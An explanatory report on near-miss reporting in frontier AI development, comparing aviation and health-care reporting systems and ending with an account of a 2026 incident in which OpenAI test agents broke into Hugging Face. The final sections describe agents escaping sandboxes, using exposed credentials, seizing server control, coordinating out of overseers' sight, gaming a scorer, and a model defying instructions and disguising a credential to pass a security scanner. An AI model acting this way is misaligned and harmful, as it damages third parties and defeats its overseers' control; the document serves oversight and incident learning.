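# Near-miss reporting in frontier AI development: formal registers and informal sharing

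## What counts as a near miss and how it can be reported

A near miss, or close call, is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, because a safeguard held or because of luck. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry all run systems for reporting such events, because a failure that hurt nobody can still show how a later one could cause harm. Near-miss reporting in frontier AI development is an attempt to do the same among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The practice is young, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI.

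In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task over many steps, to test some software on a machine that should have no internet access. The agent finds an old password in a file and tries to log in to another company's server with it. This is a near miss if the developer's firewall blocks the connection. It is also a near miss if someone left the firewall open and the login fails only because the other company changed its password last week. The second case should worry the developer more, because luck prevented the harm rather than a safeguard.

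### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities in a system that enables it to cause harm, such as an AI agent's skill at finding and using passwords. A hazard becomes a situation when the system is in an environment where it could do damage, such as when the agent runs on a machine with open internet access. In a near miss, the system has acted on its surroundings and could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances beyond its control. In a harm event, the system did cause harm, such as when the agent logs in to another company's system and deletes its files.

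The distinction between a situation and a near miss matters in practice because people find them in different ways. Hazards and situations are conditions that someone has to look for, using evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Near misses and harm events are occurrences that can leave traces in logs or in the outside world.

An incident is an event that caused harm or breached a control, though usage varies. Wei and Heim use the word for both near misses and events that caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, also counts "near harm". The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", by contrast, depends mainly on harm that has already happened. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, does too, but the OECD's public monitor of AI events collects hazards as well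 as incidents, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). The US government has its own term, "SI control near-miss" (SI stands for super intelligence). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains it as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

Whether an event counts as an incident depends on the definition. In the lucky version of the invented story, the agent got out of the machine meant to confine it. That is an incident if a breached control is enough, but there is no incident to report if the definition requires harm. Sidhu and colleagues list the border between near miss and incident among the field's open problems, and it is hard to see how two registers could pool their records without agreeing on it.

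The four stages form one part of a larger framework. Wei and Heim describe any reporting system along seven dimensions, which they drew from the literature and tried out on nine safety-critical industries:

- the policy goal: learning or accountability
- the actors who submit reports and the actors who receive them
- the type of incident: safety, rights or security
- the level of risk materialisation: hazard, situation, near miss or harm event
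- enforcement: voluntary or mandatory
- the reporter's anonymity: open, confidential (only some trusted people know the name) or anonymous
- the action after a report: sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public or affected people, an audit, or regulatory action

Proposals for AI tend to leave much of this unspecified. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles on AI incident reporting against the framework and found that three covered all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, and 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory.

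### Learning and accountability

The policy goal shapes most of the other choices. Reporting for learning is meant to prevent future harm by letting people find out what nearly went wrong and change their products and procedures. Reporting for accountability is meant to hold someone responsible for past harm, through penalties or compulsory corrections, and to deter carelessness in others.

Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both goals, because the two require conflicting designs. An agency that asks for voluntary reports of mistakes will soon receive fewer if it also issues fines. Anonymity encourages people to report, but investigators cannot contact an anonymous reporter with questions. An agency with no power to punish may win more trust, but it can do little about a company that ignores it.

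There is evidence for using mandatory reporting to hold companies accountable. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred unsafe practices. But victims may discover a data breach on their own, while a near miss has no victims and often nobody outside the company could ever know about it. Wei and Heim report a consensus in the safety literature that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment.

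Much of that literature concerns individuals, such as pilots and nurses. Frontier developers are companies, and they have other reasons to keep quiet. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, name four: a report may expose commercial secrets, damage the developer's reputation, increase its legal liability, or put it at a disadvantage if its rivals stay silent. They propose de-identification (removing names and details that would show who made a report or where the event happened) and safe harbours (promises that a report made in good faith will not be used, or not fully used, to punish the reporter). They concede that readers may still guess the developer from the evaluations a report describes. That seems likely to happen often, because there are so few frontier developers.

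### Five channels

Word of a near miss can leave a company in five ways:

- In a mandatory register, a designated body receives reports that the law requires certain organisations to make. As of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted such duties specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim (2026) in the conference version of their paper.
- A voluntary register also has a designated recipient and written rules, but nobody has to report to it. US agencies took a step towards one in October 2026, when they asked organisations that train or test advanced agents to share near misses with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes.
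- In a closed exchange, companies pass accounts to one another under an agreement that keeps outsiders out. Kolt and colleagues suggest a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any.
- A public post-mortem is a written account, open to everyone, of what went wrong, why, and what the company changed. The company usually picks the timing and the contents, so readers cannot easily tell what it left out.
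- Informal talk takes in the conversations, posts and conference talks in which people pass on lessons with no designated recipient and no set rules. It can be very quick, but it reaches whoever happens to be in the room or the thread, and it may leave no record for anyone to check.

A mandatory register also needs a reporting threshold, the test an event must meet before a company has to report it. If the threshold is too low, the receiving body gets more trivial reports than it can handle. If the wording leaves a loophole, companies use it to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim give an example from US breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, reasonably assuming that a thief could not read it. Companies in those states then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key.

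### What near misses reveal that accidents do not

Serious accidents are rare, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times and no run ends in harm. (All numbers in the two worked examples are invented.) If each run has the same chance *p* of causing harm, independently of the rest, then the chance of 1,000 harmless runs is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so at the usual 95% confidence level the clean record rules out only accident rates above about 0.3%. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without an event, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Lowering the limit to 0.03% would take 10,000 clean runs.

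Suppose the logs of the same 1,000 runs contain 20 near misses, and that each had a 1 in 50 chance of escalating into an accident. The estimated accident rate is then 20/1,000 × 1/50 = 0.0004, which is 0.04%, or one run in 2,500. The absence of accidents is consistent with this estimate, since 20 such events would all end harmlessly about two times in three. The 0.04% is a best guess that falls below the 0.3% ceiling, so the two figures are compatible, and the estimate gives the developer a much more specific idea of the rate.

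The accident estimate depends heavily on the 1 in 50 chance of escalation, which the developer can't derive from the 1,000 runs. The estimate rises to 0.2% if the true chance is 1 in 10 and drops to 0.004% if it is 1 in 500. On their own, twenty near misses without an escalation rule out only escalation rates above about 14%. Multiplying 14% by the 2% of runs that had a near miss gives a ceiling on the accident rate of 0.28%, almost the same as before the near misses were counted. The developer has to get the escalation rate from another source, such as similar events that did end badly at other companies, or simulations in which testers remove the safeguard and watch what the agent does next.

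Near-miss reporting also depends on the assumption that accidents have the same causes as near misses. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI directs the experiments, states that near misses "share causal factors with actual incidents". This is plausible for an agent that repeatedly tries to get around its restrictions until it succeeds. It is less plausible for a disaster that happens in a way nobody has seen before, and a count of near misses gives no warning of such a disaster.

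A developer can learn from near-miss records even without knowing the escalation rate. An accident shows which safeguards failed, while a near miss can show which one held, or that none did and luck prevented harm. Near misses are also far more common than accidents, at least in other fields. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harm event. Whether AI agents produce similar proportions is an open question.

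### Why counts of reports do not measure danger

The number of near-miss reports depends on how many events occur and on the chances that someone notices an event, recognises it as a near miss, and then reports it, so reports can rise even when danger does not. Suppose a developer's agents have 200 near misses in a year. Staff or monitoring software notice half of them, staff recognise 60% of those as near misses, and they report 30% of the ones they recognise. The register then receives 200 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 reports.

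The next year, the company promises not to punish anyone who reports, and willingness to report doubles from 30% to 60%. The register now receives 36 reports, although the agents had the same 200 near misses and are exactly as dangerous as before. If the company had halved its monitoring instead, the count would have dropped to 9, which would have looked like an improvement in safety.

Each of these chances can vary widely. On noticing, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. On willingness, Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings, though survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter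 some developers from testing rigorously, so a rule meant to increase the share of events that developers report could reduce the share they notice.

For the same reason, a developer with 36 reports is not necessarily more dangerous than one with 9. A fair comparison would need separate estimates of how often staff at each company notice near misses, recognize them as near misses, and are willing to report them. One way to get these estimates would be to plant harmless test events and count how many are reported.

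### From event to lesson

A near miss becomes a lesson for the industry only after four steps: detection, disclosure, analysis, and change by others. In the invented case, detection means that somebody finds the failed login, perhaps months later in a look-back review, which searches old logs for events like one that has just come to light. Such a review works only if the developer kept the logs, including records of what the agent did and any changes to its instructions or permissions. Disclosure means that an account of the event leaves the company through one of the five channels.

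Analysis means working out why the event happened, including why a working password was in a file, who left the firewall open, and whether the agent took the login to be part of its job. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for agent incidents that sorts the causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools the agent can use, and errors such as misreading a request. Wei and Heim judge that AI still lacks agreed ways of classifying and investigating incidents, so two capable teams could read the same log and identify different causes.

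Change by others means that another developer reads the account, checks its own firewalls and perhaps adds a test for agents that use passwords they find. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting reports does not produce such changes on its own. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit routines that turn observations from the field into updated evaluations, interface changes, policy revisions and guidance for operators. Outsiders can check some of the earlier steps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, assesses whether reporting rules cover near misses, and separately whether official records show that anyone received or handled a specific report. Change at a second company is much harder to observe, since a developer that finds the same open firewall on its own machines has little reason to announce it.

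## What aviation and health care learned from reporting close calls

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew into a Virginia mountain while descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary register that people often propose as a model for AI, grew out of that failure.

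### The close call before TWA 514

Flight 514 was 44 nautical miles from the airport when an air traffic controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend directly to 1,800 feet, a minimum that applied only closer to the airport. The minimum over the mountains was 3,400 feet, but the side view on the crew's chart did not show this, according to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration. On the way down, the captain noticed the higher figure on the chart's overhead view and decided that it did not apply.

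The United crew had also descended to 1,800 feet too early, and realised it only when they reviewed the approach after landing. They reported the mistake to United's Flight Safety Awareness Program, which had started that January. Pilots could report anonymously, and United promised not to punish them.

The FAA states that United did not report the event outside its own system, but the NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents) found that the airline did contact FAA staff in the Dulles control tower. The airline's representative believed afterward that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. Flight 514 got its clearance 44 miles out, so this informal understanding seems to have lasted less than six weeks.

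United's analysis was also rather shallow. The airline went through the approach with several other pilots, who all read the chart correctly, and decided it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA or change its own procedures. It sent its crews a notice reminding them to check the other minimum altitudes before descending. The reminder was sensible, but United treated the event as a misreading by the crew, even though the chart and the controllers' wording had both made the mistake easy.

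According to the FAA, a better reporting system might have saved Flight 514 if it had passed United's findings to other airlines or the regulator. I am less confident of this because the FAA already knew about the underlying problem.

According to the NTSB, TWA had written to the FAA in 1970 that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December, then cancelled the notice the following June. The US Air Force had questioned the same procedures since 1967. United's close call would have added proof that a trained crew could be misled by them at a particular airport, but the FAA might have neglected that too.

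Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment, and asked for a reporting system with immunity. The NTSB praised United's programme and regretted that its warning had not reached more people.

### How the ASRS handles a report

The FAA launched a reporting programme in spring 1975, at first inviting people to report to the FAA itself. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to someone else. That August it signed an agreement with NASA, the US space agency, which does not regulate airlines or pilots. Under this arrangement the FAA pays for the system and grants the legal protections, while NASA sets policy and runs it, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and a report goes through roughly these steps:

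1. Someone files a form online or by post. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can all report, and so can bystanders. Organisations can also send in copies of reports from their internal systems.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
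3. Analysts read the remaining reports. They include retired controllers and mechanics and both active and retired pilots, and they can contact the reporter if something is unclear.
4. NASA removes the reporter's identity. The name and contact details are on a strip of the form, which NASA stamps with the time and returns to the reporter as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and it deletes any other details that could identify the people involved.
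5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can fix it. Alerts in 1996 included one about confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport.
6. NASA publishes lessons in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, and in research reports, and it searches its database for people who ask.

The fourth step lets NASA ask the reporter questions and then makes the report anonymous, because NASA gives up its means of identifying the reporter. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

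Reporters get two separate protections. The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence in enforcement, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It can still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it on radar. The second protection, a limited waiver of penalties, covers that case. The FAA may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

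- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it

The returned strip provides that proof. The waiver therefore makes filing a report an easy way for pilots to protect themselves, and the deadline means they have to file before they know whether the FAA has noticed anything. One drawback is that the incentive is strongest when the reporter may have broken a rule. A pilot who notices a badly drawn chart but flies correctly has less to gain by reporting it.

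Airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, and filing with the ASRS does not excuse anyone from other required reports. The waiver does not cover accidents. Aviation thus mostly uses the outcome of an event to separate learning from accountability, which is easy when the outcome is as obvious as a crash.

The ASRS is one of at least eight voluntary programmes that Wei and Heim count at the FAA. Two others are useful comparisons for AI. The Aviation Safety Action Program takes reports from employees at more than 500 organisations that have signed agreements with the FAA, according to Air Facts Journal. The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program takes reports from companies. An airline or repair station discloses its own violation along with a plan to correct it, and the FAA forgoes the usual enforcement. A frontier developer that reports an agent's unauthorized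 action is in much the same position as that airline, so this programme may be a closer precedent than the ASRS.

### Closed meetings between airlines

De-identified reports leave out details that another airline's safety manager would want. Airlines can share more of these details at InfoShare, a regular meeting closed to the press and public, where their safety staff describe recent close calls to colleagues from rival airlines. This is the nearest thing in aviation to organised informal sharing. Speakers can answer questions and describe an event before the investigation is finished, and they rely on the audience to keep what they hear private.

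Confidentiality in this kind of setting may need legal support. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes an order that the FAA proposed in August 2025 and has since finalised. It covers what companies voluntarily share through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry, and generally exempts their safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records from freedom-of-information requests. The FAA reasoned that companies might hold back if the public could later read what they had said. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA can still publish de-identified findings. But the exemption makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the participants knew about a hazard, and when.

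### Whether the reports prevent accidents

According to NASA, the ASRS received 2,568 reports in March 1996, now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports, so any value most reports have comes from the patterns they form with others.

Showing that this has prevented accidents is much harder. NASA wrote in 1996 that the system had saved lives "without any doubt", but it had no similar country without an ASRS to compare with. Other safety measures also arrived at the same time. After TWA 514, the FAA required airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which alert pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. The FAA credits these systems with a major part in cutting such accidents from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Better reporting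 may also have contributed to that improvement, but the figures don't show how much.

A more recent accident shows that a register can receive the right information and still fail. On 29 January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB then counted 15,214 events between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane came close to each other near the airport. There were 944,179 commercial operations in that period (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of the events, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

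NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The Washington Examiner, citing the NTSB's findings, reported that the FAA had mostly reviewed events one by one to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Each event could comply with the rules even though the route was dangerous. The NTSB also heard that FAA staff feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA had not acted on recommendations from local controllers.

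The FAA has accepted much of this. Its administrator told a Senate subcommittee in 2026 that the agency had the data but failed to turn it into action (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). The FAA searched for similar conflicts at other airports only after an accident prompted it to, although near-miss reports are supposed to make such analysis possible beforehand. It found that controllers across the country were relying on pilots to see and avoid each other where this was not safe enough. In March 2026 it suspended the practice between helicopters and aeroplanes in busy airspace.

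Part of the trouble may be that people treat a lucky escape as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants judged managers whose projects had escaped failure by luck much more like successful managers than like failed ones. In another task, participants who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. These decisions were hypothetical and participants had little at stake, so the size of the effect in a real control tower or AI company is uncertain. Still, the experiments suggest that a bare report of a near miss could reassure people who ought to worry. A useful report would explain what prevented the harm and how easily it could have happened.

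### What went wrong when others copied the model

Health care adopted incident reporting partly to imitate aviation, but Carl Macrae, a researcher who had studied airline safety teams, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that it had copied the wrong parts. Health organisations encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated large numbers of reports as a sign of success, but put too little effort into investigating them and making changes. On this view, a hospital may learn less from a register of a million reports than from a small team that properly investigates a few dozen. Macrae's criticism is of how health care used its registers, and it leaves open whether better-resourced ones would work.

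Hospital reporting also shows the value of asking more than one group. Wei and Heim cite an emergency department study in which staff most often helped identify new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also identified some. Other studies they cite found that people worry about being identified even in anonymous systems. This worry can also affect an organisation's internal reporting if the law requires it to pass on reports with names attached. If an AI company had a legal duty to report, its engineers could likewise become less candid with their own safety team.

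The closest copy of the ASRS was the Federal Railroad Administration's Confidential Close Call Reporting System, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. So a trusted, neutral recipient is not enough to make a voluntary register work. The ASRS also had the support of its industry, which the FAA had sought by involving airlines and other groups early in the design.

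### Which features could carry over to AI

Wei and Heim looked at nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Eight of the nine had reporting systems beyond independent databases, which are still the main kind in AI. Outsiders can build a database from news stories, but they usually lack the details needed to work out causes. The US directory of dam incidents avoids this problem by drawing on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections.

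Having someone other than the regulator receive reports seems worth copying, even though it did not save the rail system. It makes reporters less afraid and avoids a conflict of interest, since a regulator may not want to collect reports that reflect badly on its own work. Managers in Washington, for example, discouraged reports. The NTSB is a related model for investigations. It has no regulatory powers, and it lets affected companies take part, which gives them access to the findings and so a reason to cooperate.

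AI probably also needs reports from several directions. If an agent tries an old password on another company's server, the developer's logs may show what the agent was doing, but only the other company can see how close the agent came to getting in. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, while the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of many kinds at a single point of contact and sends each to the right agency. A single contact is simpler for someone who does not know whether they have seen a safety failure or a cyberattack.

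Clear definitions matter, particularly where companies have something to lose. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. One of them later recalled its vehicles over the problem the regulator had identified. An AI developer could just as easily argue that an agent's login attempt was a product fault or a test that went slightly wrong.

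### How far the aviation analogy holds

The TWA and United crews flew the same approach to the same runway, so a warning from one applied directly to the other. Frontier developers train different models and run them in different software, so an odd behaviour in one model may not occur in another. The environments in which agents operate overlap more, because agents at several companies may use the same operating systems, code libraries and cloud services. Lessons about containing agents should therefore spread more easily than lessons about why a particular model misbehaved.

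Repairs also differ between aviation and AI. The FAA could have charts redrawn and clearances reworded, and every airline would benefit. Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix at the level of the model. A developer who retrains a model not to use passwords it finds still cannot be sure that it never will.

The ASRS also relies on personal incentives that are mostly missing in AI. A pilot who reports is protecting a licence, whereas an AI researcher generally has no licence to lose and is more likely to worry about their job. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions. If the company reports, its lawyers and executives will have a say in what it discloses.

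Competition may be the most serious difference. A crash at one airline can put people off flying, which gives its rivals some reason to help prevent the next one. AI developers have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data, and others may need that information to understand a near miss. Some details could also help attackers. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, who collected proposals on AI incident reporting, warn against sharing active security threats before someone has fixed them. Wei and Heim note that if developers and regulators built the close relationship that the FAA has with airlines, it could raise concerns that the industry had captured its regulator.

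Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, still recommends aviation as a guide. He argues that public collections of AI incidents depend on media reports, which rarely help anyone learn how a serious incident was prevented. In *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), he calls for a system in which reporting is voluntary, published reports do not identify the reporter, reporters get limited immunity from fines, and filing takes little effort. A trusted third party, backed by regulators, would run the database and give reporters a receipt before removing their details. The design is close to that of the ASRS, which also returns a strip to reporters as a receipt.

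Miles Brundage and colleagues reached similar conclusions by thinking about incentives. In a 2020 paper that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote at length, they observe that a company bears the downsides of disclosing an incident while everyone shares the benefit. They propose that a neutral body collect incidents under non-disclosure agreements and anonymise them. This could make competition less of an obstacle, if the reports stay anonymous.

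In a 2023 survey of 51 experts in AI safety and governance, 76% strongly agreed and 20% somewhat agreed that leading AI developers should report accidents and near misses to appropriate state bodies and to one another. Agreeing with that statement takes little effort, however, and most US railroads declined to join a system with a similar purpose.

Shrishak's offer of immunity also depends on reporters facing penalties without it. Pilots send reports to NASA partly because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences, and the waiver would otherwise be no use to them. Likewise, safe-harbour proposals for AI offer little to a developer that faces no penalty for an unauthorized action by its agent.

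## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nearly everything outsiders know about the break-in comes from accounts the two companies chose to publish and from a short investigation OpenAI agreed to. These accounts also describe several earlier escapes, some of which OpenAI staff had noticed weeks before.

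The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct internet access. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they worked their way into Hugging Face's own servers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

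### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on its blog three days later. Its staff had used AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but they found no evidence of tampering with the public models. They also concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, though they did not know which model powered it. The company informed law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

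OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service, and they alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they combined it only because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials.

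OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, one day after making the connection but eight days after the break-in had ended.

### What each account added

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) identified the models and said they had broken in to get the solutions to a test they were taking. It did not mention any earlier escapes. A week later, it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations.

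Hugging Face then published a longer technical post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

OpenAI discussed the earlier escapes in a last-minute talk at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August. The talk revealed that agents had been using improvised message boards since May. Two days later, Willison (2026) turned the video into a written chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. For three weeks, the talk and what people wrote about it were the only public sources on the precursors.

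OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. The company had the best access of anyone, including to its own logs and the written reasoning from millions of training and test runs. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. The report is the only one of the accounts that covers the whole period from the spring to 19 July in detail. However, OpenAI decided what to include and did not explain why staff had let a suspicious run continue in June. It was still reviewing how it responds to such events.

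METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board.

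METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not looking for solutions as OpenAI had first stated. Many had been given impossible tasks and had already worked out the answers by other means, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without accessing Hugging Face. This matters to other developers because keeping test solutions off the internet would not have stopped agents that already had the answers.

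Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but METR found none that tried to alert a human and only three to six that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone.

### What the independent investigators could not examine

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, which METR says greatly strengthened the report.

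The three reviewers could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The reviewers also had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing and warns that its summaries may be too charitable.

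The agreed scope is a bigger problem for anyone interested in near misses. It left out the events of May, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. It therefore provided an independent check on how the agents behaved during the attack, but hardly any on the weeks when OpenAI might have prevented it.

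METR also did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledges that this affected some editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Regulators face much the same conflict between learning and accountability when they collect voluntary reports. METR depended on OpenAI's consent, unlike the NTSB, which does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. The Decoder reports that for a fuller inquiry, METR would want to search training data for similar incidents and run experiments on what caused the behaviour.

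### What OpenAI staff had already seen

OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to compare what the agents did with how staff responded at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Response that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed | None |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving one another notes on the server, and one used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential | None |
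| 26 May | Agents gained unapproved internet access, and others used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | Around this time, an internal team saw message board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the server | Staff investigated an alert and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop |
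| 4–6 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed the server | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the server and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming | None until the alert of 19 July |

The event of 8 May was a near miss that had most of the elements of the July break-in: an impossible task, a persistent agent and a shared server that offered a possible way out. By 26 May, agents had breached a control and altered things on another company's platform, which is an incident under any definition that counts breached controls. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity with the July attack.

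Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the technical report by saying that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is fair overall, but staff did investigate twice and make repairs. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know it existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

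The repairs of early July also dealt with the server rather than the agents. Staff sensibly removed the exposed credential and blocked the route to administrator control, but the test still included impossible tasks and the agents still shared a server. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. United Airlines' reminder to its crews before the crash of TWA 514 had a similar weakness.

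### The long-horizon model

A separate group of incidents involved a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after it took several unwanted actions, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner while trying to recover other systems' private solutions.

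OpenAI built new tests from these failures, added a monitor that follows a whole run rather than judging one action at a time, and restored limited access. It did not date the incidents, but it wrote on 20 July that access had resumed "several weeks ago", so the escape to GitHub probably happened in June at the latest. OpenAI therefore very likely knew before the break-in that one of its models would keep trying to get out of a sandbox in situations where earlier models had stopped.

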